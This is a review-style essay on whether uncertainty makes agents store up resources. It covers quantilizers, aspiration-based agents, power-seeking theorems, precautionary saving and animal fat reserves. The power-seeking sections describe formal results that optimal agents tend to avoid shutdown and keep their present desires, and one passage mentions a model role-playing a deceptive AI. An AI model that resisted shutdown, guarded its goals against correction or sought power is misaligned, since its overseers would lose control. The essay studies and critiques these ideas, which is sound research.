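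Suppose the trusted distribution consists of a thousand equally likely ways to stock the woodshed, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer picks at random from the ten highest-ranked plans, so the chance of each rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, a factor of 100. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most one time in 10,000. The bound holds even if the utility function ranks the disastrous plan first.

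The same limit applies to Armstrong's worry that a satisficer may find it effective to hand its work to a maximiser. A quantilizer will rarely do this if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

Quantilizing also limits recounting. Suppose half of all people would count the logs once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times, and so on. If more counts always rank higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will count at least seven times, and about eight and a half times on average, which is more than most people would. But its number of counts doesn't grow without limit, as the maximiser's does, when the effort per count falls to zero, because so few people would count a thousand times.

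### Where the quantilizer's bound fails to help

One chance in 10,000 may still be too high, especially if the agent acts often. Over 10,000 separate jobs, the person in the example has about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster, while the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 63%. The risk can grow faster when decisions build on each other. If the agent quantilizes two successive decisions separately with q = 0.01, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely as they are for the person. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) presents a version of quantilization for sequences of decisions and an algorithm that computes it in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

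The bound also offers little protection when most of the plans that would accomplish a task are unsafe. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) considers such a case, in which an AI is told to meet a specification such as curing cancer. Picking at random among the successful plans would usually produce an unsafe one. The bound still holds, but if success is rare in the trusted distribution, q has to be very small for the agent to succeed at all, and 1/q is then very large.

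The designers also need a distribution they can trust. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) suggests asking a language model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would do the task, then sampling many answers and keeping the best. Lowering q makes the answers more capable but takes them further from ordinary human behaviour. The model might role-play a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant scientist. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because any gain in power brings a similar gain in danger. A commenter replied that the fair comparison is with agents that don't imitate people.

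A further condition applies when the designer cares about hidden value as well as hidden harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance if the agent's score may overstate how good an action is but can understate it only by a limited amount. Without that limit, rare actions of great hidden value could make up for a lot of hidden harm in the trusted distribution, and a quantilizer might discard those actions while keeping the harmful ones. When the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

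Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, giving each agent a score that differed from the real aim. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations, achieved the real aim better than maximisers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Much of the protection seems to have come from using sensible demonstrations.

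### Aiming for a range

An aspiration-based agent aims for an amount within a range instead of as much as possible. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give such an agent a set of acceptable expected totals, which can cover several quantities at once. For example, the set might require ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

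With a single quantity, the method works by balancing. Suppose the robot should bring in 100 logs on average. It is free to consider any action, and picks a cart that would bring 120. Since this overshoots, it pairs the cart with a counteracting choice, a sledge that would bring 90, and takes the cart with probability one third:

(1/3) × 120 + (2/3) × 90 = 100

In a longer task, the agent sets a new aspiration after each step so that the average over all possible outcomes stays within the original range. Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves this whenever the initial aspiration is feasible.

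A mean-preserving spread doesn't affect whether this agent has met its target. If the cart brings either 100 or 140 logs instead of a certain 120, the average is still 120 and the same mixture works. The drawback is that the owner may never get exactly 100 logs. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could also favour plans with less variable totals, which would give it a reason to respond to uncertainty.

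The method can also use the probability of an event as its quantity, which directly addresses the recounting problem. The owner could ask for at least a 95% chance that the shed holds 100 logs. A robot with 5% doubt would already meet this aspiration, and one with 15% doubt would need a little over one round of checks. The owner could also set an upper limit of 99%, so that a plan to become more certain than that would miss the target.

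Many plans may satisfy an aspiration, so Dima and colleagues add safety criteria for choosing among them. One is to avoid situations in which the agent could, by fault or on purpose, make the future very unpredictable. They advise against minimising measures of such risks, because that would bring back extreme optimisation. They prefer to choose at random, with safer actions more likely to be picked. But their guarantee assumes that the agent's world-model is correct. If it is imperfect, they suggest that the agent might explore to improve it, in which case uncertainty would again lead the agent to do more.

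### When the agent doesn't know what it can reach

A learner may not know whether its standard is attainable. Researchers have studied this with Risk-sensitive Satisficing, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. According to *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025), the algorithm stops exploring once it finds an action that exceeds its aspiration level.

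Whether the agent stops then depends on where its "good enough" level is set. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), a level between the rewards of the best and second-best actions makes satisficing the same as optimising, because only the best action meets it. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), if the level is too high, exploration doesn't settle because the learner finds nothing good enough.

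Such persistence may not even increase an agent's reward. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models agents that keep a strategy if its reward meets their threshold and otherwise try another at random. When neighbouring strategies have unrelated rewards, an agent that is always satisfied earns the average reward, and so does one that is never satisfied, because it abandons even the best strategies it finds. Agents earn the most with a threshold somewhat above the average reward.

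In Simon's account, an agent's aspiration level falls after repeated failure, so an agent that started with too high a standard would eventually accept some available option. But he also expected the level to rise after easy successes, and Schmidtz observes that people's idea of good enough tends to rise with their expectations. An agent whose standard adjusted this way would stop when resources were scarce, but might never stay satisfied for long when they were plentiful.

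## Do the power-seeking theorems show that uncertain agents seek resources?

Over the past decade, researchers have proved several theorems about whether most possible goals would favour gaining power. The probabilities in these power-seeking theorems usually describe an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal, like that of the stranger in the railway station who doesn't know where a traveller is going. They are easy to mistake for the agent's own uncertainty.

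Suppose the traveller can choose between two trains. One goes to a junction with connections to Ashby, Barton and Corley, and the other runs non-stop to Denby. The traveller has ranked the four towns and will go to her favourite. The stranger knows nothing about her tastes and can treat all 24 possible rankings as equally likely. Denby comes first in six of them and another town comes first in the other eighteen, so the chance that she takes the junction train is 3/4. Each ranking with Denby first can be turned into three rankings with another town first by swapping Denby with each of the other towns, which is why the rankings that favour the junction outnumber the others three to one.

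Now suppose the traveller herself is uncertain. She thinks one of the four towns would suit her far better than the rest, but she doesn't know which, and she must buy a through ticket before she leaves. Every ticket gives her a 1/4 chance of reaching the right town, so she has no reason to prefer the junction train. If she expected to learn more on the way, she would have a reason to prefer it, but that reason would come from the chance to learn, not from counting rankings.

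### What the theorems assume

One of the earliest power-seeking theorems involves no uncertainty. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), and Thorstad (2024) restates it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The agent's universe is divided into regions. At each step the agent moves resources between regions and acts within them, and its utility is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions. If it is indifferent to a region and could gain utility by using that region's resources elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. If it cares about the region, the same holds whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

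Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with regions made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. It can scramble a 1 to release a unit of energy, then spend that unit turning a 0 into a 1. Suppose its home region has a weight of 1 and contains five 0s, while a neighbouring region has a weight of 0.2 and contains eight 1s. Scrambling five of the neighbour's 1s to fill the home region loses 1 point per step and gains 5, so the agent does it. It leaves the other three alone because its home region has no 0s left. Thorstad points out that the result depends on the weights. If designers gave the region where people live the highest weight, resources would flow into it.

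*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Actions may have random results, but an optimal policy takes their probabilities into account. A state's power is roughly the average reward per step that an optimal agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two such states has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of the two rewards.

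Turner and colleagues proved two main results:

- Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after one include a copy of the options after the other. The action with more options is then optimal for most reward functions, however much the agent discounts the future.
- An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will, for most reward functions, avoid ending up in any one particular state for good. This includes being shut down, provided it has enough other places to settle.

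"Most" here means that if you shuffle which states get which rewards in any reward function, at least half of the shuffled versions that favour one side over the other favour the side with more options. This count doesn't require anyone to be unsure of the goal, and Turner and colleagues say that their results don't depend on such uncertainty.

The theorems also prove less about resources than the papers' titles might suggest. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources. They also show that seeking power can be a detour. In one of their examples, the more powerful position has a power score of 3/4 and the less powerful one 2/3, but heading for the more powerful one is optimal with probability only 1/3. Similarly, a slow train to Ashby, Barton and Corley offers a choice of more towns than a fast train to Ashby and Barton, but it is the better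 choice only for a traveller going to Corley.

### Agents that don't maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent need not be a maximiser. It is enough for the agent to be retargetable, meaning that rearranging its goal can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every goal that leads to the smaller set has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger one, then at least n times as many goals lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

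They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximises utility survives in the other four.

On average, a satisficer dies as often as the maximiser. Suppose it accepts anything worth at least 5 and picks at random among the acceptable outcomes. Death is acceptable in four of the six orders, and the satisficer then chooses it half the time, so it dies with probability 1/3. An agent that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random also dies a third of the time. Survival is more likely because it covers two of the three outcomes, and any rule that responds only to the utilities picks each outcome equally often across the six orders. An agent that always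 walks into the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

One of Turner and Tadepalli's agents does start without knowing its rewards. It plays the game Montezuma's Revenge, where it has five possible opening moves and must try them to learn what reward each one brings. For every reward function that leads it to prefer "down", at least four lead it to prefer one of the other moves. The same bound holds for an agent that knows the rewards from the start, so the theorem gives no evidence that uncertainty strengthens the tendency.

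In the same game, the result depends on whether the goals are about moves or final outcomes. Suppose every opening move except "down" leads to death. If we shuffle rewards among the moves, most goals favour a move other than "down", but if we shuffle them among the final outcomes, most goals favour "down", because staying alive keeps more outcomes within reach.

### Random desires and uncertain acts

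Gallow allows the agent to be unsure what its acts will do, which is closer to the question of how uncertainty affects behaviour. The agent still knows what it wants, but an observer treats its desires as random. If the agent has two acts to choose from, the observer should think it equally likely to prefer either one. If it has three or more, the observer should think it more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance.

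Suppose the agent can take one of three boxes. The red box contains a lamp, the blue box contains a kettle, and the grey box contains either a saw or a rope, with equal probability. The observer draws the utility of each item independently from the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected utility of the grey box is the average of two draws, so its standard deviation is only about 0.71. Averages tend to fall in the middle, and the best of three options usually has an unusually high score. The observer's forecast is therefore:

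| Box | Chance that the agent prefers it to both others |
|---|---|
| Red (a lamp) | 34.8% |
| Blue (a kettle) | 34.8% |
| Grey (a saw or a rope) | 30.4% |

In general, the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, so it shrinks as an act spreads its probability over more outcomes. If the grey box were equally likely to contain any of a hundred items, the chance of the agent choosing it would fall to 25.2%. Gallow proves that it can't fall below 25% when there are three acts with separate outcomes. This limit depends on the outcomes being separate, because if the saw and the rope were also available in boxes of their own, the grey box could never be better than every other option.

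Here the agents' own uncertainty makes them slightly more cautious on average. An agent that could look inside the grey box before choosing would take that box a third of the time, whatever it contained. Not knowing the contents lowers this to 30.4%.

Uncertainty can have the opposite effect on individual agents. Suppose an agent values the saw at 4, the rope at −1, the lamp at 1 and the kettle at 0. The grey box has an expected utility of 1.5, so the agent always takes it. If the agent could look inside first, it would take the box only when the saw was there. None of these agents is averse to risk, since each compares expected utilities.

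Gallow doubts that this bias favours gathering resources or improving one's own intelligence. An agent can't easily predict what a cleverer version of itself would choose, so becoming cleverer may leave more to chance.

Gallow finds two other biases. One is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between prizes a and b, but changing its desires now would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it prefers. If it changes them, it gets a with changed desires, which it may value differently from getting a with its desires intact. If the observer draws the values of these three outcomes from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better with probability 2/3.

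The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. An agent that sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one will probably pass up the first, because the first is its favourite only one time in ten. This bias differs from a drive to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. An agent with random desires is much more likely to play if it can commit to a plan in advance, because most plans start with playing.

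Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and the biases that do exist may be small. In the box example, the agent is more likely to take the lamp than the grey box, but it probably won't take the lamp.

### When is one position more powerful than another?

Tarsney replied to Gallow and Thorstad in 2025 with a more general model. The agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. A strategy for the tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting set of probabilities a lottery. A position is more powerful if it gives the agent a wider range of lotteries to choose from. There are several ways to define "wider", and they support predictions of different strength about an agent with a random utility function:

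| How position X compares with position Y | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | More likely to be X than Y |
| X extends the range of Y in every direction | X, with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more, but only after we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to be X as Y |
| X extends the range of Y in every direction, but only after we relabel the outcomes | More likely to be X than Y |

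The second row can justify taking risks. Suppose position Y gives three outcomes equal probability, and position X lets the agent move a tenth of the probability from any outcome to any other. If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, Y is worth 0.5 and X is worth 0.6. It should accept up to a one-in-six chance of the worst outcome to reach X instead of Y. An agent that is certain of its goal will take this gamble, so the willingness to take risks for power doesn't come from doubt about what it wants.

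With some idealisation, these definitions count several familiar means as power. Survival counts because a dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living one could roughly reproduce it by doing nothing. Gallow's roulette player is not a counterexample, because the safe option ends its choices too. Free information also counts, since it never removes a lottery and may add some. An agent with no doubts would gain nothing from free information, so uncertainty does make knowledge one more thing for the agent to seek here.

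However, positions often can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

| What the agent values | Ruling one outcome out | Making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
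| One outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. An observer who doesn't know which kind is more common can't tell which position a random agent will prefer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions avoids this problem, so no measure of power can predict the choice in every case.

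We can better predict an agent's choice when one option offers absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No option can be better for an expected utility maximiser, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. The theorems are therefore more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-total control than about one among many rivals, for which pursuing power carries great risks and rules out other things it may want. Even an agent with a good chance may not pursue power if its prospects are already excellent or the downsides are very large.

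An agent can have power in this sense without taking any from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that each would accept any topping another proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises only when agents want different things and won't give way.

### From most goals to actual agents

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs but asks from whose perspective "most" matters. An agent unsure of its reward already accounts for that doubt when it calculates expected reward, so how it would behave under a shuffled reward function doesn't affect its choice. The claim matters only to an outside observer who thinks the agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled goals. That assumes designers have little control over the goals they produce, which the theorems don't show. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers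 usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad's Dreamland problem challenges the counting. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the railway example, we could divide Denby into five districts and count each as a separate destination. The chance that the traveller's favourite lies beyond the junction would fall from 3/4 to 3/8, although the trains are the same.

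One reply is that a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much alike and not be tempted by their number. But an observer would then have to know what the agent cares about before counting states, and the theorems were meant to apply without that knowledge. If we instead accept the result, it follows that designers could prevent the danger by building a Dreamland.

Counting goals is also a poor way to predict what an agent with moral scruples will do. In another of Thorstad's examples, a person deciding whether to help an old lady could instead rob, insult or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of those acts, but that is no reason to expect someone even moderately decent to do any of them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, makes a related criticism of Bostrom's informal argument. Bostrom's argument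 needs an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of the two main accounts in the philosophical literature supports its alarming conclusion.

Tarsney answers part of this criticism. Thorstad objected to theorems built on simple reinforcement learning, and Tarsney's results hold for any utility function over the outcomes of a finite decision tree. But Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that their training may make them uninterested in power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as proved in the settings the theorems cover, but describes the results as tendencies across possible goals, "not facts about any fixed agent". To predict that uncertainty will make a particular agent gather more resources, we would need to know what it values and what it is unsure about.

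## Does not knowing what the future will require make an agent store up?

Economists have studied this question for an agent that knows what it values and is uncertain only about how much it will have or need later. They use the term "precautionary saving" for the extra amount the agent stores because of that uncertainty. In *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, Heinzel and Peter trace the idea to John Maynard Keynes and John Hicks, and date the first formal analyses to the late 1960s.

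Suppose a farmer has ten sacks of grain in his barn and expects ten more from next year's harvest. He cares equally about both years, and stored grain neither spoils nor grows. If the harvest is certain to be ten sacks, he eats ten each year and saves nothing. The harvest could instead be five or fifteen sacks with equal probability, which keeps the average at ten.

Let u(c) be the utility of eating c sacks in a year, s the number of sacks he saves, and Y the harvest. He chooses s to maximise:

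u(10 − s) + E[u(Y + s)]

Here E means the average over the possible harvests. At the best s, one more sack is worth as much this year as it will be, on average, next year:

u′(10 − s) = E[u′(Y + s)]

u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more sack. If marginal utility falls in a straight line, its average over harvests of five and fifteen equals its value at ten, so the risk doesn't change how much the farmer saves. If it falls steeply at first and then flattens out, a poor harvest raises the value of a sack by more than a good harvest lowers it. On average a sack is then worth more next year than this year, and the farmer saves until the two values are equal again. A curve with this shape is convex, which means that the third derivative of u is positive. Leland (1968) first identified this condition in *Saving and Uncertainty*.

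Logarithmic utility satisfies it. Marginal utility is then 1/c, so with no saving a sack is worth 0.1 this year. Next year it is worth 0.2 after a poor harvest and 0.067 after a good one, an average of 0.133. The best s solves:

1/(10 − s) = ½ × 1/(5 + s) + ½ × 1/(15 + s)

This simplifies to 2s² + 20s − 25 = 0, so the farmer saves about 1.12 sacks.

By contrast, a farmer with the quadratic utility c − c²/60 saves nothing. His marginal utility is 1 − c/30, a straight line. An extra sack is worth 0.83 after a poor harvest and 0.5 after a good one, and the average, 0.67, equals its value at ten sacks.

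### Why risk aversion is not enough

The quadratic farmer does dislike the risk. A certain harvest of ten sacks gives him a utility of 8.33, and the risky one gives him 7.92 on average. But saving doesn't remove the risk, because the harvest still varies by five sacks either way. Saving only means he has more grain in the barn when it does, which helps only if the same variation hurts him less when he has more.

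The swing lowers the quadratic farmer's expected utility by 0.42 units however much he has stored. It lowers the logarithmic farmer's by 0.144 with an empty barn and by 0.113 with 1.12 sacks saved. In 1990 the economist Miles Kimball gave the name prudence to this second pattern, in which the loss shrinks as savings grow. He measured it by −u‴/u″, by analogy with the usual measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′.

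Once the logarithmic farmer has saved his 1.12 sacks, his risk aversion would lead him to give up about 1.2 sacks of next year's average harvest to be rid of the risk. His prudence leads him to save as much as he would if the harvest were certain but 2.25 sacks below average. Kimball and Philippe Weil prove in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* that the saving motive is always the stronger one if risk aversion falls as wealth grows. Most economists find that assumption reasonable, since a rich man worries less than a poor one about losing ten coins.

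Precautionary saving also has a limit. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, so a sack can never be worth more next year than it would be after a total crop failure. A farmer who knew that the crop would fail would save five of his ten sacks, and uncertainty about the harvest can't make him save more than that. Similarly, any agent in this two-period setting saves at most what it would save if it were certain of the worst outcome it thinks possible.

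Uncertain needs work much like uncertain income. At the mountain hut, a mild winter takes sixty logs and a hard one takes a hundred and forty. If the robot knew the winter would take a hundred, it would fetch a hundred. If the two winters are equally likely, each log after the sixtieth has an even chance of being burned. The robot should then fetch all hundred and forty if the effort per log is less than half of what a needed log is worth, and only sixty if it is more. Uncertainty can therefore make the robot store either more or fewer logs than the hundred it would fetch if it knew it needed that many.

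### When the store itself is at risk

So far we have assumed that whatever the farmer stores in his barn is safe. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) begins with two economists who seem to disagree. Kenneth Boulding expected people in secure jobs to save less than people who might lose theirs. Alfred Marshall thought that insecurity had discouraged saving in early times, because a peasant who saw his neighbour's savings stolen learned to enjoy what he had while he could.

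Sandmo reconciles them by separating two risks. Boulding's worker is unsure of his income, and his savings are the only part of his future he can count on. Marshall's peasant is unsure of the savings themselves, so the more he saves, the more he stands to lose. Sandmo proves that greater income risk raises saving if people become more willing to gamble on future consumption as they shift consumption from the present to the future. Under the same assumption, greater risk to the savings makes saving less attractive but also makes a larger reserve more necessary.

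Which effect is stronger depends on how fast extra grain loses its value. Suppose the marginal utility of consumption c is c^−α, which falls faster when α is larger, with α = 1 being the logarithmic case. Suppose also that there will be no other harvest and the farmer can carry grain forward only by sowing it. His store is then at risk, because each sack sown is equally likely to return half a sack or one and a half. If each sack returned exactly one, he would sow five.

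| α | Change in saving when the harvest is risky | Change in saving when the store is risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.89 sacks | −0.17 sacks |
| 1 | +1.12 sacks | None |
| 2 | +1.48 sacks | +0.36 sacks |

All three farmers are prudent and save more when the harvest is risky, but only the third also saves more when the store is risky. Anyone arguing that an uncertain agent will pile up resources therefore needs to show that the pile will still be there when the agent wants it.

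### Reducing a loss or preventing it

Besides saving, the farmer who worries about fire can divide his grain between two barns, so that a fire destroys less of it, or hire a watchman, so that a fire is less likely. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished these responses in 1972, calling measures that reduce the size of a loss self-insurance and measures that make it less likely self-protection. According to Courbage's summary in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (2001), they found that buying insurance replaces self-insurance but may encourage self-protection. This can happen if the insurer charges less for a guarded barn.

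*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) shows that a more risk-averse farmer spends more on self-insurance, such as a second barn, but not always more on self-protection, such as a watchman. The second barn costs money in every case but improves the worst one, so it narrows the gap between a good year and a bad one. If the barn burns down despite the watchman, the farmer loses the watchman's wages as well as his grain, which leaves him worse off than if he had hired nobody.

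Suppose the logarithmic farmer has twenty sacks and a fire would destroy ten. A watchman cuts the chance of fire by ten percentage points, which saves one sack on average. A farmer indifferent to risk would trade up to one sack for the watchman, whatever the initial chance of fire.

| Chance of fire without and with a watchman | Most the logarithmic farmer would pay |
|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | 1.27 sacks |
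| 55% and 45% | 0.92 sacks |
| 95% and 85% | 0.72 sacks |

Risk aversion makes the farmer willing to pay more for the watchman when fires are rare, because hiring him makes the outcome less variable, but willing to pay less when fires are almost certain, because hiring him then makes the outcome more variable.

The middle row shows the effect of prudence alone. At a price of one sack, hiring the watchman changes neither the average outcome, 14.5 sacks, nor the variance, so the quadratic farmer, who is risk-averse but not prudent, is indifferent. The logarithmic farmer refuses because his worst outcome would fall from ten sacks to nine, and he values grain most when he has least. Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, conclude that prudence and prevention "tend to be opponents rather than allies", contrary to what the everyday words suggest.

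Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, find that an agent whose prudence is positive but falls with wealth still spends more on prevention than a risk-neutral one if its prudence is below a threshold. Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, find that when the agent can also save, greater risk aversion always raises self-insurance but raises self-protection only when the loss is unlikely enough.

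*Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model* (Menegatti, 2009) shows that prudence increases prevention if the agent pays for it one period before the danger. Prevention then works like saving. If a farmer pays a watchman out of this year's grain and the barn still burns, he is no poorer next year than if he had hired no one, and he is richer on average because a fire is less likely.

There is some evidence that the conflict is real. In *Prudence and Prevention*, Mayrhofer and Schmitz combined measurements of people's risk preferences with records of their health behaviour, treating flu vaccination as self-protection and mammograms as self-insurance. They found that prudence reduced prevention among people over sixty. So an agent that stores up against disaster won't necessarily also work to make the disaster less likely.

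### What households do

Surveys broadly support the theory of saving. Dimou, Dossche and colleagues (2026) at the European Central Bank used a survey that asks euro-area households how predictable their finances are. Households that reported more uncertainty saved more and spent less on both durable and everyday goods.

It is harder to say how much wealth people hold for this reason. *How Important is Precautionary Saving?* (Christopher Carroll and Andrew Samwick, 1998) estimated how the wealth of American families varied with the uncertainty of their incomes. It then simulated what households would own if all were as secure as the most secure group, and attributed 39% to 46% of the sample's wealth to differences in uncertainty. *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive*, by Arthur Kennickell and Annamaria Lusardi, found a smaller role for precaution, using a survey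 question about how much precautionary wealth people wanted. Almost every type of household wanted some, but only older people and business owners wanted large amounts.

Sandmo had warned against testing the theory by comparing farmers and businessmen with wage earners. The income of the self-employed depends partly on what they have saved and invested, so they face a mixture of Boulding's and Marshall's kinds of risk. People who choose risky occupations may also be less worried by risk to begin with, which would make the effect of uncertainty look smaller than it is.

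Koşar and Melcangi (2025), in *Subjective Uncertainty and the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, measured how much of some extra income American households would spend. People who were less certain of their future earnings would spend a larger share, although the share levelled off as uncertainty grew. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls this a challenge to the conventional model of saving.

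This need not count against precaution as such. The farmer with logarithmic utility eats half of any extra sack if the harvest is certain and about 55% of it if the harvest is risky, because the extra grain also eases his worry about next year. Over many years, though, a farmer facing more risk should build up a larger store, which would make him less sensitive to a windfall. The evidence seems to count against this long-run prediction.

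### Fat as insurance

Animals store energy as fat, which keeps them alive when they find no food, but a heavier animal needs more energy and is slower to escape predators. According to the insurance hypothesis, animals and people have evolved to store more fat when their access to food is uncertain. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016) set out the hypothesis with a simple model in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*.

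In each period the model animal finds food with probability p, can eat up to ten units of it, and burns one. It is safe from starvation with two units of reserves, has an even chance of starving with one, and dies with none. Each extra unit of weight raises its risk of dying from other causes by 1%. Nettle and colleagues worked backwards from the last period to find how much the animal should eat at each level of reserves:

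- If food is certain (p = 1), it should eat only when its reserves fall to two units.
- If p is 0.8, it should start eating at four.
- If p is 0.4, it should start at seven.

When p is lower, the animal carries more reserves because it faces more periods without food, not because the average amount of food also falls. An animal that found exactly four units in every period, the same average as when p is 0.4, would still need reserves of only two. The store is also limited, since an animal with very high reserves should eat nothing and let them run down.

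The best experiments are on birds. In one that Nettle and colleagues describe, captive greenfinches got either unlimited food or the same total amount at unpredictable times of day, which is close to a mean-preserving spread. Ten of the eleven birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule. Low-ranking willow tits, which other birds can push away from food, carried the most fat, and they lost weight when experimenters removed the dominant birds.

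Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, review later experiments in which birds put on weight without eating more. In one set, starlings with unreliable access to food gained about 3% in body weight, and in the experiment that recorded feeding in detail, they did so while eating about 13% less. Starlings in a separate nineteen-week experiment gained a similar amount but regrew their feathers more slowly and showed signs of faster ageing. These birds seem to have built their reserves by cutting back on maintaining their bodies, so an agent can store more without taking more from its surroundings.

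However, zebra finches don't show the effect, and starlings lost weight when their feeding time was cut severely. It is also unclear whether unpredictability matters or only irregularity. Starlings that lost their food for four hours at the same time each day gained as much weight as those that lost it at random times, though Bateson and Pepper point out that the birds may not have learned the schedule.

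The evidence on people is weaker. Nettle and colleagues combined 125 papers and found that the odds of high body weight were 21% higher among people who reported insecure access to food (95% confidence interval 14% to 29%). The association appeared in women in rich countries but was close to zero in men, in children, and in low- and middle-income countries. Nettle and colleagues suggest that differences in the advantages and disadvantages of fat might explain part of this pattern, but the basic hypothesis doesn't predict it.

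In *Epidemiological foundations for the Insurance Hypothesis*, Boden and McLeod object that most of the studies observed people only once and controlled poorly for other causes. Obesity might make people more likely to see their food supply as insecure. Only one study had followed changes in both food security and weight, and it found no association between them. Bateson and Pepper reply that measuring insecurity twice doubles the error, so such a study could easily miss a real effect. They agree that nobody has shown directly that food insecurity causes weight gain in humans.

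Another problem is that people with insecure access to food usually have less money for it, and so eat differently. *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* reports 48% higher odds of obesity with moderate insecurity but no significant increase with severe insecurity, and attributes the pattern mainly to poor diet. But *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity* found a higher risk with severe insecurity in an upper-middle-income country, and no difference between the sexes. The bird experiments are much better evidence that unreliable supplies lead to storage, because the experimenters controlled both how much food was available and when.

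### Refusing the gamble and filling the barn

The same uncertainty can encourage a risk-averse agent to store grain while discouraging it from gambling for more. Such an agent may therefore accumulate resources even though great wealth usually involves great risk.

The uncertainty that leads the logarithmic farmer to save also makes him more reluctant to bet. Suppose someone offers him a bet to win or lose five sacks. If he is certain to have twenty sacks without the bet, he accepts when his chance of winning is at least 56%. If he is equally likely to have ten or thirty, he needs a chance of at least 61%.

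He is far more reluctant to risk most of his grain. Suppose he has twenty sacks, and a raid on a distant granary has a 10% chance of success but leaves him with two sacks if it fails. He should refuse unless success would leave him with at least twenty billion sacks. A farmer with α = 2 should refuse however much the granary holds, yet he also stores the most against a risky harvest, 1.48 sacks in the earlier table.

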